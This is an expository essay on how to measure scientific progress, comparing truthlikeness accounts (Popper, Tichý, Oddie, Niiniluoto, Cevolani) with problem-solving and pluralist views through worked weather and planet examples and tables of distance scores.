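# Measuring scientific progress: closeness to the truth or several criteria relative to a goal

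## What counts as scientific progress, and why false theories make it hard to measure

Scientific progress is change that improves science. A historian can record that chemists dropped one theory for another without judging whether the switch was good. Calling the switch progress means judging the new theory better than the old one by some standard, and philosophers of science disagree about what the standard is. Much of the difficulty arises because most of the theories in the history of science that look like great advances are false.

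Newton's mechanics is the usual example. Kepler held that the planets move in ellipses around the sun, but in Newton's theory they also pull on one another, so no orbit is exactly an ellipse. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory the acceleration increases slightly as a body nears the ground. If Newton's theory is true, both earlier laws are strictly false. But his theory is false too. It gives a body of mass m moving at speed v a kinetic energy of ½mv². Einstein's theory adds further terms, the largest of which at ordinary speeds is ⅜mv⁴/c², where c is the speed of light. At the earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, the correction is less than one part in a hundred million, but near the speed of light Newton's formula is badly wrong. In his 1905 work Einstein treated that formula as an approximation to his own, and Joseph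 Agassi (2011) finds the idea of closeness to the truth already implicit there.

Hardly anyone would say that physicists should have stayed with Galileo, so physics improved even though one false theory replaced other false theories. In what respect did it improve?

Finnur Dellsén's survey of the debate, *Scientific Progress* (2018), gives a longer series of the same kind. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton took atoms to be indivisible. J.J. Thomson concluded from his work with cathode rays that atoms contain electrons, spread evenly through a positively charged mass. Ernest Rutherford fired alpha particles through gold foil and inferred that most of an atom's mass sits in a small nucleus. Niels Bohr revised Rutherford's model, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger proposed a fully quantum mechanical one. Every model before Schrödinger's is false, and his may be too. Dellsén uses the series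 against what he calls the naïve view, that science progresses when scientists discover the truth about something. On that view, none of the steps up to Bohr's model was progress.

The naïve view might be rescued if scientists did learn something strictly true at each step, only vaguer than the theory they wrote down, such as that matter is approximately as Thomson described it. Alexander Bird, who identifies progress with the growth of knowledge, argues this way. Ilkka Niiniluoto, the leading defender of the truthlikeness view, replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) that scientists usually state their theories exactly, and that when they propose a theory they don't know how wide a margin of error would make it true. He adds that astronomers rejected Ptolemy's earth-centred system outright rather than keeping it as "approximately Ptolemy". This case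 seems harder for Bird to explain, since no margin of error would make it true that the earth is stationary rather than orbiting the sun.

Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), trace the puzzle to three beliefs that many people hold together. Realists think that inquiry aims at the truth about some matter. Optimists think that inquiry has historically progressed towards its aim. Fallibilists think that our theories are false, or very probably false, and will be replaced by other false theories. Anyone who holds all three beliefs has to say that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others, and then explain what "closer" means. Giving up one of the beliefs avoids this problem, but a pessimist must then deny that physics has progressed since Galileo, and a philosopher who gives up truth as the aim must find another aim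 that physics has come closer to.

As a young man in 1919, Karl Popper heard Einstein lecture in Vienna. It struck him that a better theory could displace Newton's physics and that Einstein thought his own might fall in turn. Popper's early philosophy allowed science only one kind of progress, the refutation of theories. Refutation tells scientists that a theory is false, but not whether it is closer to the truth than the theory before it. From 1960 he defended a notion of verisimilitude, or truthlikeness, meaning how close a theory is to the whole truth about a question. In a passage that Johansson (2016) quotes in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, Popper explains that he wanted to be able to say, with a good conscience, that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably untrue and yet "a better approximation to truth than Newton's". He adds that he has no criterion for telling when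 the notion applies, just as there is none for truth. Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved in 1974 that his formal definition could not rank one false theory above another, but the reason for wanting a definition remained.

### What is being judged

Science can improve when laboratories win more funding, universities open posts to people they used to exclude, or training gets better. Philosophers set these improvements aside and ask about cognitive progress. Niiniluoto explains it as success in seeking knowledge or truth, and Dellsén as improvement in our theories and other representations of the world. Darrell Rowbottom, in *Scientific Progress* (2023), a short book on the debate, complains with some justice that both build their own answers into the question. He prefers the philosopher Larry Laudan's definition of cognitive progress as progress with respect to "the intellectual aspirations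 of science". Laudan's wording is fairer here because it leaves open whether those aspirations include usefulness in framing and solving problems.

A standard of progress must also specify what it applies to. Rowbottom calls the things being judged "goodness bearers" and the properties that improve them "goodness makers". Theories are the obvious bearers, but models, explanations, single experimental results, methods and instruments are also candidates. The choice of bearers and the choice of makers constrain each other. If truth is the only goodness maker, a method cannot be a bearer, because methods are neither true nor false. So anyone who thinks gene splicing was itself progress, apart from what biologists learned with it, needs a criterion besides truth to judge it by.

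Whether a change counts as progress also depends on the subject. *The Noetic Approach* frames the question as which cognitive changes "with respect to a given topic or phenomenon X" are improvements with respect to X. It makes sense to ask whether Einstein's theory of gravity improves on Newton's, but there is no need to ask this of Darwin's theory, which is about a different subject.

### Three distinctions

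**Constituting progress and promoting it.** If a government doubles its research budget, discoveries will probably follow, but nobody knows or understands anything new just because the money has arrived. The money promotes progress, while the discoveries constitute it. This distinction resembles the one between instrumental and intrinsic value. It entered the recent debate in a 2008 exchange between Rowbottom and Bird.

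It is harder than it looks to say what promotion is. Causing some later progress is not enough. Dellsén, in *Promoting Scientific Progress* (2025), imagines a botched experiment that leads a team to mend its mistakes and get a good result, when the same team would have got further still had the first run worked. The botch caused progress without promoting it. Dellsén therefore compares what an episode E leads to with what would have happened otherwise, and weights each possible future by its chance. E promotes progress to the extent that the left side exceeds the right:

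Σ ρ(Dᵢ) · Ch(E □→ Dᵢ) > Σ ρ(Dᵢ) · Ch(Dᵢ)

Each Dᵢ is a course that science might take, and ρ(Dᵢ) is the amount of progress in it. Ch(E □→ Dᵢ) is the objective chance that science would take that course if E happened, and Ch(Dᵢ) is the chance of that course without assuming E. Suppose a field has two possible futures, one containing 10 units of progress and the other 2, and a new microscope would raise the chance of the better one from 0.2 to 0.5. Expected progress then rises from 3.6 to 6, so the microscope promotes progress even if, by bad luck, the worse future comes about.

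The formula does not define a unit of progress. The function ρ has to come from some account of what constitutes progress, and any account will do. This makes the distinction very useful to people who believe in a single measure. They can agree that a better method or a handier classification is valuable and say that its value lies in the progress it makes likely. Rowbottom is less sure that the distinction is easy to draw for things so central to scientific work. The scanning electron microscope led to new truths, but one might also argue that it was an intellectual advance in its own right because of what it enabled scientists to do. Bakshi (2025), in *On Scientific Progress*, rejects the distinction altogether.

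Whether a step in science is an improvement is a different question from whether it looks like one on present evidence. In the 1970s chemists published hundreds of papers on polywater, supposedly a polymer made of water molecules. Scientists now think the substance was something else. A chemist of the time may have had decent grounds for thinking the field was moving forward, even though it was not. Progress can also go unrecognized. Niiniluoto suggests that Alfred Wegener's hypothesis of continental drift was close to the truth well before geologists had the evidence to rate it highly.

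A definition of scientific progress is different from a test for it. Citation counts are at most a test, because a much-cited paper has influenced its field, as Niiniluoto says, but a field can move in the wrong direction. Philosophers disagree about whether successful prediction is a test of progress or part of progress itself. Those who judge progress by truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth, take a successful prediction as a sign that a theory is getting something right about the world. If science aims to solve problems, as other philosophers think, then a successful prediction is a solved problem and so is part of the progress. The two sides may still disagree about this even if they agree about every experiment ever run.

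Laudan ruled out truth as an aim of science because, in his view, a goal can't guide rational choices if scientists can never tell whether they have reached or approached it. Niiniluoto thinks this demand is too strong. He argues that it can be reasonable to pursue a goal without being able to certify that it has been reached, as long as there are fair indicators of getting nearer. Popper's refusal to supply a criterion places him closer to Niiniluoto than to Laudan.

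### Why probability cannot be the measure

Judging theories by how likely they are to be true fails at both ends of the probability scale. This measure would be convenient, because scientists already have methods for weighing evidence, and credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, can be ranked.

Oddie and Cevolani's example of the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight, shows why a theory's probability does not measure its closeness to the truth. Suppose an astronomer who does not yet know the number gives credence 0.2 to seven, 0.5 to eight and 0.3 to nine. "There are exactly eight" then has probability 0.5, while "there are between seven and nine" and "there are zero or more" both have probability 1. Ranking by probability therefore puts an empty claim above the complete and correct answer. Once the astronomer learns that there are eight, "there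 are nine" has probability zero, the same as "there are nine billion", although it is wrong by only one planet. Newton's mechanics, like "there are nine", has probability zero, because physicists know it to be false as an exact and universal theory. Every refuted theory before it also has probability zero, so probability cannot be used to rank them.

Niiniluoto uses decision theory to show that the failure at the top of the scale is quite general. Let h₁ to hₙ be all the complete answers to a question, exactly one of them true, and let g be any claim that joins some of them with "or", such as "seven or eight". Suppose that truth is the only thing worth having, so that accepting g scores 1 if g is true and 0 if not. The expected score of g on evidence e is the sum of the probabilities of the answers it allows, which is P(g | e), the probability of g given e. Adding another "or" to a claim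 never lowers this score and usually raises it, so the rule favours less informative claims, and a scientist who maximises the score will accept only what is already certain.

Popper had made the informal version of this argument in 1934, and concluded that good theories are bold and improbable. But improbability alone is no better a measure than probability, because the most improbable claim is a contradiction, which rules out every possibility, including the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* attributes probability's failure as a measure to a confusion between seeming to be true and being similar to the truth. The whole truth about a question is the complete answer, which says more than any partial answer and is therefore the least probable of all the true claims about that question.

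### The answers on offer

If neither truth nor its probability can measure progress, there are four main proposals for what can. For Popper and Niiniluoto, science progresses when a theory gives way to one that is more truthlike, whether or not either is true. For Thomas Kuhn and Laudan, it progresses when fewer or less important problems remain unsolved, as judged from within the research tradition that set them. Shan's recent, related view counts proposing useful new problems as well as solving them. Bird holds that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, which requires true belief backed by evidence, so a lucky guess does not count. Dellsén replaces knowledge with understanding, roughly the ability to explain and predict a phenomenon correctly, and does not require scientists to have justification for the theories they use.

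In their usual form, these accounts are all what Rowbottom calls monistic, meaning that each recognises a single kind of achievement, while pluralist accounts recognise several. Kuhn himself, writing in 1977, listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as values by which scientists judge theories. Ten years earlier, Isaac Levi had argued that the cognitive aim of an inquiry is a weighted combination of goods that can conflict. In *Progress in Science* (2026), Hong Hui Choi goes further and doubts that science has one defining aim, because so much of it happens in hospitals, companies and armies. He thinks progress consists of achieving particular aims within science, provided that those aims are good.

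Believers in truthlikeness and goal-relative pluralists disagree about whether the world fixes one measure of progress or there are several, whose weight depends on what a theory is for. Human interests matter on either view, because someone has to choose the question. But a believer in truthlikeness thinks that once the question is settled, the facts alone determine which of two answers is better, while a pluralist thinks that this also depends on what the answer is for. An engineer calculating the loads on a bridge, for example, would get the same figures from Einstein's physics as from Newton's, to any precision she could use, but with much more work. A believer in truthlikeness will say that Einstein's is still the better theory of motion and gravity, and that Newton's is a convenient tool for this job. A pluralist can say that Newton's theory is better for the bridge and Einstein's is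 better for correcting the clocks on a navigation satellite.

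## How closeness to the truth is defined and calculated

If the facts alone settle which of two false theories is better, closeness to the truth must be defined without mentioning what the theories are for. Popper distinguished two problems. The logical problem is to say what it means for one theory to be closer to the truth than another, supposing that we know the truth. The epistemic problem is to judge which theory is closer when we don't. Philosophers usually work on the logical problem with toy examples, because they can stipulate the truth and check whether a definition ranks the obvious cases correctly.

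### Popper's definition

Popper treated a theory as the set of all the statements that follow from it. If the theory is true, all these consequences are true. If it is false, some of them are false, but many are still true: "there are nine planets" entails that there are more than five. Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B when A has every true consequence that B has, A has no false consequence that B lacks, and A does strictly better on at least one of these counts. Write T(A) for the true consequences of A and F(A) for the false ones. Then A is closer than B if

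T(B) ⊆ T(A) and F(A) ⊆ F(B), with a strict difference in at least one of the pairs,

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

Popper's definition gives sensible results for true theories. They have no false consequences, so a true theory that entails another and says more is closer to the truth. Among true theories, the whole truth is the closest and a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", is the furthest away. For these theories, the definition gives Popper the notion he wanted, one that "combines truth and content" (quoted in Cevolani, 2017, *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*).

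He needed the definition to work for false theories, but it fails completely for them. The standard illustration is a weather report that states three facts: whether it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, the report "cold, rainy and windy" gets one fact wrong and "cold, dry and windy" gets two wrong. Any decent definition should therefore put the first report closer to the truth.

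Popper's definition can't rank the first report as closer to the truth than the second. The first report has a true consequence that the second lacks, "rainy". But it also entails "cold", which is false. Together, these entail "cold and rainy", a false consequence that the second report also lacks.

Avoiding the falsehood "dry" does not help the first report, because the report also loses a truth that the second one entails, "if it is cold, it is dry". This statement is true because it isn't cold, and logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its first part is false. The second report entails the statement because it entails "dry". The first report does not, since it entails "cold" and would then have to entail "dry" as well.

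In *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the general proof, which has the same two steps. Let A be any false theory and f any false consequence of A.

- If A has a true consequence a that B lacks, then "a and f" is a false consequence of A. B lacks it, because otherwise B would entail a.
- If B has a false consequence g that A lacks, then "if f then g" is a true consequence of B. A lacks it, because A entails f and would otherwise entail g.

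So a false theory A cannot satisfy the definition, whatever B is. By this definition, Newton's mechanics is not closer to the truth than Galileo's laws, or even than a tautology. Counting consequences instead of comparing the sets doesn't help either. In the weather example, every complete but false report has 128 logically distinct consequences, 64 true and 64 false, whether it is wrong about one fact or all three.

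Tichý and Miller published this result independently in 1974. Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, notes that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 without publishing it. Popper responded that the notion did not need a precise logical definition. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls this response disappointing. It was weak because critics could now ask whether "closer to the truth" means anything when applied to two false theories.

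He was also tempted to drop the condition on false consequences and compare only the true ones. One false theory could then be closer to the truth than another, but exactly when it is logically stronger. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". The child's play objection is that once we know a theory is false, we could improve it by adding any further claim, however absurd.

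### Counting mistakes

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, working separately, based a new definition on similarity. Three yes-or-no facts about the weather give eight possible states, some of which resemble the actual weather more than others do. The simplest measure of a possibility's distance from the truth is the share of the three facts that it gets wrong. The truth itself is at distance 0, three possibilities are at 1/3, three are at 2/3, and "cold, dry and still", which gets all three wrong, is at 1. Miller objected that the count depends on which facts we treat as basic.

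Most claims allow more than one possibility. "Hot" allows four, because it leaves open whether there is rain or wind. To score such a claim, we need a rule that combines the distances of these possibilities from the truth into one number. Hilpinen looked only at the nearest and furthest possibilities. In 1977 Niiniluoto suggested averaging these two distances, but a rule of this kind ignores the possibilities in between. It would give "Either I'm right about all three facts or wrong about all three" the same score as saying nothing.

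Tichý, and later Oddie, averaged over every possibility that the claim allows. If claim A allows |A| possibilities and d(w) is the distance of possibility w, then

distance of A = (1/|A|) × Σ d(w), summing over the possibilities w that A allows.

A claim with a lower average distance is closer to the truth. "Hot" allows four possibilities, at distances 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so its average is 1/3. "Hot and rainy" allows only two, at 0 and 1/3, so its average is 1/6. "Cold, rainy and windy" allows only one, at 1/3, so its average is also 1/3.

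On this measure, a true claim about one fact ties with a false report that gets two facts right and one wrong. (The table of averages in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "hot" at 1.3 mistakes, which would put it behind the reports with a single mistake, but its four possibilities have 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes, which average exactly 1.) The vaguer truth "hot or rainy" allows six possibilities, and its distance from the truth is 7/18, or about 0.39, so the false report is closer. Popper wanted verdicts of this sort, but his own definition could not give them. In Cevolani's scientific example, Newton's theory seems closer to the truth than the statement that planets orbit the sun, although the theory is false and the statement is true.

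Averaging also avoids the child's play objection, because adding to a false claim may make it better or worse. "Cold" has an average distance from the truth of 2/3. Adding "rainy", which is true, reduces the distance to 1/2, while adding "dry" increases it to 5/6. Even adding a truth can make a theory worse if that truth is vague. Niiniluoto's *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness* gives an example from when Pluto still counted as the ninth planet. Suppose our theory is that there are ten or twenty planets, and we learn, correctly, that there are nine or twenty. If we simply add this to the theory, we conclude that there are twenty, which is much further from the truth than our original theory.

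### An odd result about true claims

Averaging can rank a weaker true claim as closer to the truth than a stronger one, a consequence that many philosophers dislike. For example, the true claim "hot or dry" rules out the two possibilities in which it is both cold and rainy. The remaining six are at distances 0, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, so the average is 1/2. The claim "hot or dry or windy" is also true, but it is weaker because it allows "cold, rainy and windy" as well. That possibility is at distance only 1/3, so adding it brings the total to 10/3 over seven possibilities and lowers the average to 10/21, or about 0.48.

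Worse, a tautology also averages 1/2, because it allows all eight possibilities. So "hot or dry", which is true and gives some information, is no closer to the truth than a tautology.

The result violates a principle that Popper valued highly, that the stronger of two true claims is always closer to the truth. Oddie calls this the value of content for truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an argument against it that uses the number of planets, now eight. The false claim that there are between ten and twenty planets can be strengthened in stages until it becomes "there are twenty". Each claim is stronger than the last and, intuitively, further from the truth. Adding "or eight" to every claim makes them all true, so by the principle each is now closer to the truth than the last. It would be strange if this small addition turned a steady decline into a steady improvement, so perhaps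 a stronger truth can be less truthlike than a weaker one.

This gives averaging less support than it seems to. If each number's distance is its difference from eight, the average distance for "eight, or between ten and twenty" is about 6.4. The average rises to 8.4 for "eight, or between seventeen and twenty", then falls to 6 for "eight or twenty". So averaging puts the strongest claim in the series closest to the truth, the opposite of what the argument requires. The intuition is doubtful here anyway, because an astronomer who knows that the number is eight or twenty needs only one easy observation to find the answer.

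Part of the disagreement is about method. Tichý trusted judgements about particular cases and tested definitions against them. Popper and Miller were suspicious of such intuitions and gave more weight to general principles like this one. Niiniluoto is willing to adjust either to fit the other, and he kept the principle.

### Two measures with weights

Niiniluoto's own measure, known as min-sum, has two parts. One is the distance of the nearest possibility that the claim allows, which is 0 for every true claim. The other adds up the distances of all the possibilities that the claim allows and divides by the total for all the possibilities there are. A vague claim allows more possibilities and so has a larger sum, and leaving a remote possibility open costs more than leaving a nearby one open. The formula is

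distance of A = γ × min d(w) + γ′ × [Σ d(w) over the possibilities in A ÷ Σ d(w) over all possibilities],

where γ is the weight on being nearly right and γ′ is the weight on being informative. In the weather example the distances of all eight possibilities add up to 4.

With both weights at 1/2, "hot or dry" scores 3/8 and "hot or dry or windy" scores 5/12, so the stronger truth is now closer, as Popper wanted. "Hot" and "cold, rainy and windy" are also no longer tied, and "hot", the true claim, is slightly closer to the truth. "Hot" has a minimum of 0 and a sum of 4/3, which gives 1/6. "Cold, rainy and windy" has a minimum of 1/3 and a sum of 1/3, which gives 5/24.

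"Hot" comes out closer than the false report only because of the weights, and the order reverses if γ′ is more than 4/3 of γ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents min-sum without dividing the sum of mistakes by the overall total, which in this example gives informativeness four times the weight of being nearly right. Its table therefore ranks a report with one mistake ahead of "hot". It also ranks "cold, dry and still" ahead of "cold and dry", although "still" only adds another mistake. Equal weights reverse this last ranking.

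Cevolani, Crupi and Festa (2011), in *Verisimilitude and Belief Change for Conjunctive Theories*, put the weighing of truth against error into a single number. They look only at what a theory says about the basic facts, and score it as

truthlikeness of A = (share of facts right) − φ × (share of facts wrong).

Here a higher score is better, and φ (phi) is a positive number. When φ is 1, a mistake lowers the score as much as a correct statement raises it. When φ is below 1, getting facts right matters more than avoiding mistakes, and when it is above 1, avoiding mistakes matters more. "Hot" gets one fact out of three right and scores 1/3 whatever φ is. "Cold, rainy and windy" gets two right and one wrong, so it scores 2/3 − φ/3. This false report therefore scores higher than "hot", which is true, only if φ is below 1. If φ is above 2, it scores lower than saying nothing, which scores 0. The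 facts about the weather don't determine what φ should be.

The following table gives the scores of ten claims, with equal weights for min-sum. In the two distance columns, lower is better.

| Claim | True? | Average distance | Min-sum distance | Right minus φ × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hot and rainy | yes | 0.17 | 0.04 | 2/3 |
| hot | yes | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1/3 |
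| cold, rainy and windy | no | 0.33 | 0.21 | 2/3 − φ/3 |
| hot or rainy | yes | 0.39 | 0.29 | none |
| hot or dry or windy | yes | 0.48 | 0.42 | none |
| hot or dry | yes | 0.50 | 0.38 | none |
| a tautology | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| cold | no | 0.67 | 0.50 | −φ/3 |
| cold, dry and still | no | 1 | 0.63 | −φ |

The φ-weighted measure gives no useful score to "hot or rainy", because that claim doesn't determine whether it is hot or whether it is rainy. Cevolani and his colleagues offer the measure only for theories that are lists of basic claims joined by "and". Only 27 of the 256 logically distinct claims about three yes-or-no facts are of this kind.

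In *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, Cevolani and Festa (2018) extend it to the rest by counting partial information. "Hot or rainy" does not entail "hot", but it is hot in four of the six possibilities that the statement allows, compared with half of all possibilities. They score this as 2 × (4/6 − 1/2) = 1/3. "Rainy" also scores 1/3, and "windy" scores 0, since it is windy in three of the six possibilities. The average over the three facts is 2/9. With φ set to 1, this measure is the averaging measure on a different scale, because the score is always 1 minus twice the average distance. For "hot or rainy", this gives 1 − 2 × 7/18 = 2/9.

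The equivalence makes the odd result easier to understand. "Hot or dry" makes "hot" more likely and "rainy" less likely by equal amounts, so it scores 0. Adding "or windy" gives a little information in favour of "windy", a third truth, and the score rises to 1/21. But the equivalence does not persuade everyone that averaging is right. On both versions, "cold" is further from the truth than "cold or still", because the second claim gives less false information. Niiniluoto told Cevolani and Festa that he disagrees. He sees no improvement, because the nearest possibility is equally near the truth in both cases and "cold or still" is less informative.

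### What the three approaches demand

Philosophers sort these definitions into three approaches.

On the content approach, closeness to the truth depends only on whether a claim is true and how informative it is. Of two true claims, the more informative one is therefore closer to the truth. The approach doesn't distinguish well between false claims. "There are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false and about equally informative, so they should be about equally close to the truth, which is hard to believe. If the whole truth is that it is hot, rainy and windy, the worst possible claim on this view is the least informative falsehood, that it is not all three.

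The consequence approach compares true and false consequences, as Popper did, but counts only the relevant ones. This excludes the two statements that made his definition fail. "Cold and rainy" only joins two consequences that already count separately, and "if it is cold, it is dry" only weakens "dry". The φ-weighted measure takes this approach, with the basic facts as the relevant consequences. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner also count an either-or statement when the theory entails nothing more specific. They give "hot or dry" a truthlikeness of 1/6 and "hot or dry or windy" 1/9, so their measure respects the value of content for truths. The partial-information measure is a counterexample to their expectation that consequence accounts in general would do so.

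The likeness approach judges a claim by how similar the possibilities it allows are to the actual state of affairs. The worst claim is now "cold, dry and still". Schurz and Weingartner object that even if we agree on how far each possibility is from the truth, there are many ways to combine those distances into one for the claim, and apparently no objective way to choose among them. Oddie answered with three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* sets out.

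- Uniform distance: if all the possibilities that a claim allows are at the same distance, the claim is at that distance too.
- Pareto: if we replace one possibility in a claim with another that is at least as close to the truth, the claim does not move further away.
- Difference: the effect of such a replacement depends on nothing except the distances of the two possibilities and the number of possibilities that the claim allows.

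All three conditions are plausible, and only averaging, including weighted averaging, satisfies them all. Min-sum violates the first. A claim that allows only "cold, rainy and windy" and "hot, dry and windy" has a min-sum distance of 1/4, although each of these reports on its own has a distance of 5/24.

In 2007 Sjoerd Zwart and Maarten Franssen used Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems to argue that no real compromise between the content and likeness approaches is possible. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, objected that they had defined both approaches too narrowly, since their content approach excluded Popper's original definition and their likeness approach excluded Tichý's averaging. Using broader definitions, Oddie proved that the content, consequence and likeness approaches are compatible, "but only just", and that the drawbacks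 of combining them are too great.

If a claim's distance from the truth is the average distance of the possibilities it allows, and a stronger truth must always be closer, then every false claim is further from the truth than a tautology. A tautology allows every possibility. A claim that excludes just one false possibility is also true, but stronger, so it must have a lower average. Excluding a possibility lowers the average only if that possibility is further away than the average of all the possibilities, so every false possibility must be further away than that average. A false claim allows only false possibilities, so it must be further from the truth than a tautology. The weather example avoids this conclusion only by breaking the rule about stronger truths. In that example, the false claim "cold, rainy and windy" is at a distance of 1/3, which is less than the overall average of 1/2.

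One way to satisfy both demands is to set every false possibility at distance 1 from the truth. "Hot and rainy" is then at distance 1/2, "hot" at 3/4 and a tautology at 7/8, so stronger truths are closer. But every falsehood is at distance 1, so, as with Popper's definition, Newton's theory would be no closer to the truth than Galileo's.

At least one of these principles has to be given up, and hardly anyone who wants a measure of progress will give up the idea that some falsehoods are better than empty truths. Oddie keeps the likeness principles and lets a weaker truth sometimes count as closer to the truth than a stronger one. The alternative is to keep Popper's principle about truths and drop the demand for averaging, but Oddie points out that the remaining demands are then too weak to pick out a single measure. Niiniluoto's formula satisfies Popper's principle with any positive γ and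 γ′, including weights that reverse the order of "hot" and "cold, rainy and windy".

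## The case for measuring progress by truthlikeness

Philosophers who measure progress by truthlikeness disagree about the formula for calculating it, but they roughly agree on which theories should score highly. According to Tambolo's *Scientific Progress, Verisimilitude, and Evidence* (2011), a theory is highly truthlike if it makes many claims about its subject and many of them are true, or almost exactly true.

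Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, builds a definition of progress on this idea. Let C* be the complete truth about a question, as far as the available concepts can express it, and let Tr(H, C*) be the truthlikeness of theory H, on a scale from 0 to 1. The step from theory H to theory H′ is progress exactly when

Tr(H, C*) < Tr(H′, C*).

Scientists can make progress in this sense by moving from ignorance to a true theory, or from a true theory to a stronger true one. They can also move from ignorance to a falsehood that is close enough to the truth, or from one falsehood to a closer one.

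The gas laws are a simple example of one falsehood replacing another. The ideal gas law says that pV = RT for one mole of gas, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. It is false of real gases, because their molecules attract one another and take up space. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected for both effects, using a for the attraction and b for the size of the molecules:

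(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

Setting a and b to zero reduces the equation to the old law. Physicists have since corrected this equation too, so it is also false. Niiniluoto still counts it as progress because it is closer to the truth about real gases than the old law.

Niiniluoto thinks Oddie's averaging measure can't give a plausible account of progress, because on that measure moving from "hot or dry or windy" to the stronger truth "hot or dry" would be a step backwards. This is a fair complaint, although scientists seldom propose disjunctions as theories.

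Moti Mizrahi objects that the truthlikeness view makes progress too easy. He thinks it implies that a scientist can get closer to the truth just by attaching "or" and some true statement to a theory, and science plainly doesn't advance like that. Cevolani and Tambolo reply in *Why Adding Truths Is Not Enough* that an arbitrary true addition doesn't bring a theory closer to the truth. The weather example supports them. "Cold, rainy and windy" is at an average distance of 1/3 from the truth. Attaching the true statement "or else it is hot or dry" gives "hot or dry or windy", which is at an average distance of 0.48. The min-sum distance rises too, from 0.21 to 0.42.

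Mizrahi's trick does work if the scientist uses "or" to add the whole truth to the theory. "Cold, rainy and windy, or else hot, rainy and windy" amounts to "rainy and windy", which is closer to the truth on both measures. Niiniluoto accepts that this is progress. But nobody could use the trick on purpose without already knowing the whole truth.

Kuhn had a more basic doubt about whether it helps to imagine one full and true account of nature as science's goal. Niiniluoto answers that we can compare two theories without measuring how far either is from a final goal. The numbers 5 and 7 are both infinitely far from infinity, yet 7 is closer than 5 to every number from 7 upwards, so in a good sense 7 is further along. Similarly, we can compare how close two theories are to the complete truth that can be stated in a given set of concepts, as long as those concepts can express both theories, even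 if scientists later find richer ones.

### Why later theories predict better

Kuhn and Laudan, who both define progress by solved problems, admitted that they couldn't explain why science is so good at prediction and control. Realists think closeness to the truth explains it, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if a theory kept making surprising, correct predictions while being nowhere near the truth. Niiniluoto prefers a comparative version of this argument. Special relativity explains several phenomena more accurately than Newton's mechanics does, as we would expect if it were closer to the truth, so we should tentatively conclude that it is.

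Laudan and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested that the success of our theories needs no explanation, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. Niiniluoto replies that this explains how we came to have successful theories, but not why any one of them succeeds or keeps succeeding.

Laudan also asked why a theory that is merely close to the truth should predict well. Niiniluoto claims only that the success of such a false theory will be approximate, average and probable. In the weather example, "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "hot, dry and still", and it answers two of the three basic questions correctly instead of one. But someone who only wants to know whether it is hot would do better with the second report. Greater truthlikeness is a reason to expect better predictions overall, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer to a particular question.

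Laudan's best evidence against the link is historical. Theories of the ether and of caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, had some success although neither substance exists. Niiniluoto prefers to compare theories in pairs. Phlogiston theory was wrong about burning, but it improved on earlier theories by treating fire as a process rather than a substance, and the oxygen theory that replaced it was closer still to the truth. So each refuted theory on Laudan's list may belong to a series that was getting closer to the truth.

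This argument needs a clear sense of "more successful". In *Empirical Success, Closeness to Evidence, and Approximation to the Truth*, Cevolani and Tambolo (2023) observe that realists and antirealists agree that some theories are more successful than others, but that the few definitions of success philosophers have offered are doubtful. The lack of a definition hardly matters when one theory predicts everything its rival does and more. But if each theory correctly predicts something that the other gets wrong, we need to know how to weigh the predictions before we can infer anything about truthlikeness.

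### Estimating truthlikeness when the truth is unknown

In 1984 Laudan dismissed talk of verisimilitude as "so much mumbo jumbo". If nobody knows C*, nobody can work out Tr(H, C*). Some realists, such as Stathis Psillos, are content with an intuitive notion of being near the truth, but Niiniluoto thinks that this leaves Laudan's complaint unanswered. His own answer is to estimate a theory's truthlikeness in the way that a gambler works out the expected value of a bet:

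ver(H/E) = Σ P(Cᵢ/E) · Tr(H, Cᵢ).

Each Cᵢ is one complete account of how things might be, and P(Cᵢ/E) is its probability given the evidence E. Tr(H, Cᵢ) is how truthlike H would be if Cᵢ were the truth. We multiply the two numbers for each Cᵢ and add up the products.

Suppose a forecaster in a windowless office gives probability 0.6 to its being hot, rainy and windy, 0.3 to cold, rainy and windy, and 0.1 to cold, dry and still. Let truthlikeness be 1 minus the average distance. The report "hot, rainy and windy" would score 1 in the first case, 2/3 in the second, where it makes one mistake, and 0 in the third. Its estimated truthlikeness is therefore

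0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.80.

The more cautious "rainy and windy" has a probability of 0.9, but its estimated truthlikeness is only 0.77. The table shows the calculation, with two other claims for comparison.

| Claim | Probability | Score if hot, rainy, windy | Score if cold, rainy, windy | Score if cold, dry, still | Estimated truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | 0.6 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.80 |
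| rainy and windy | 0.9 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.77 |
| hot, rainy and still | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.53 |
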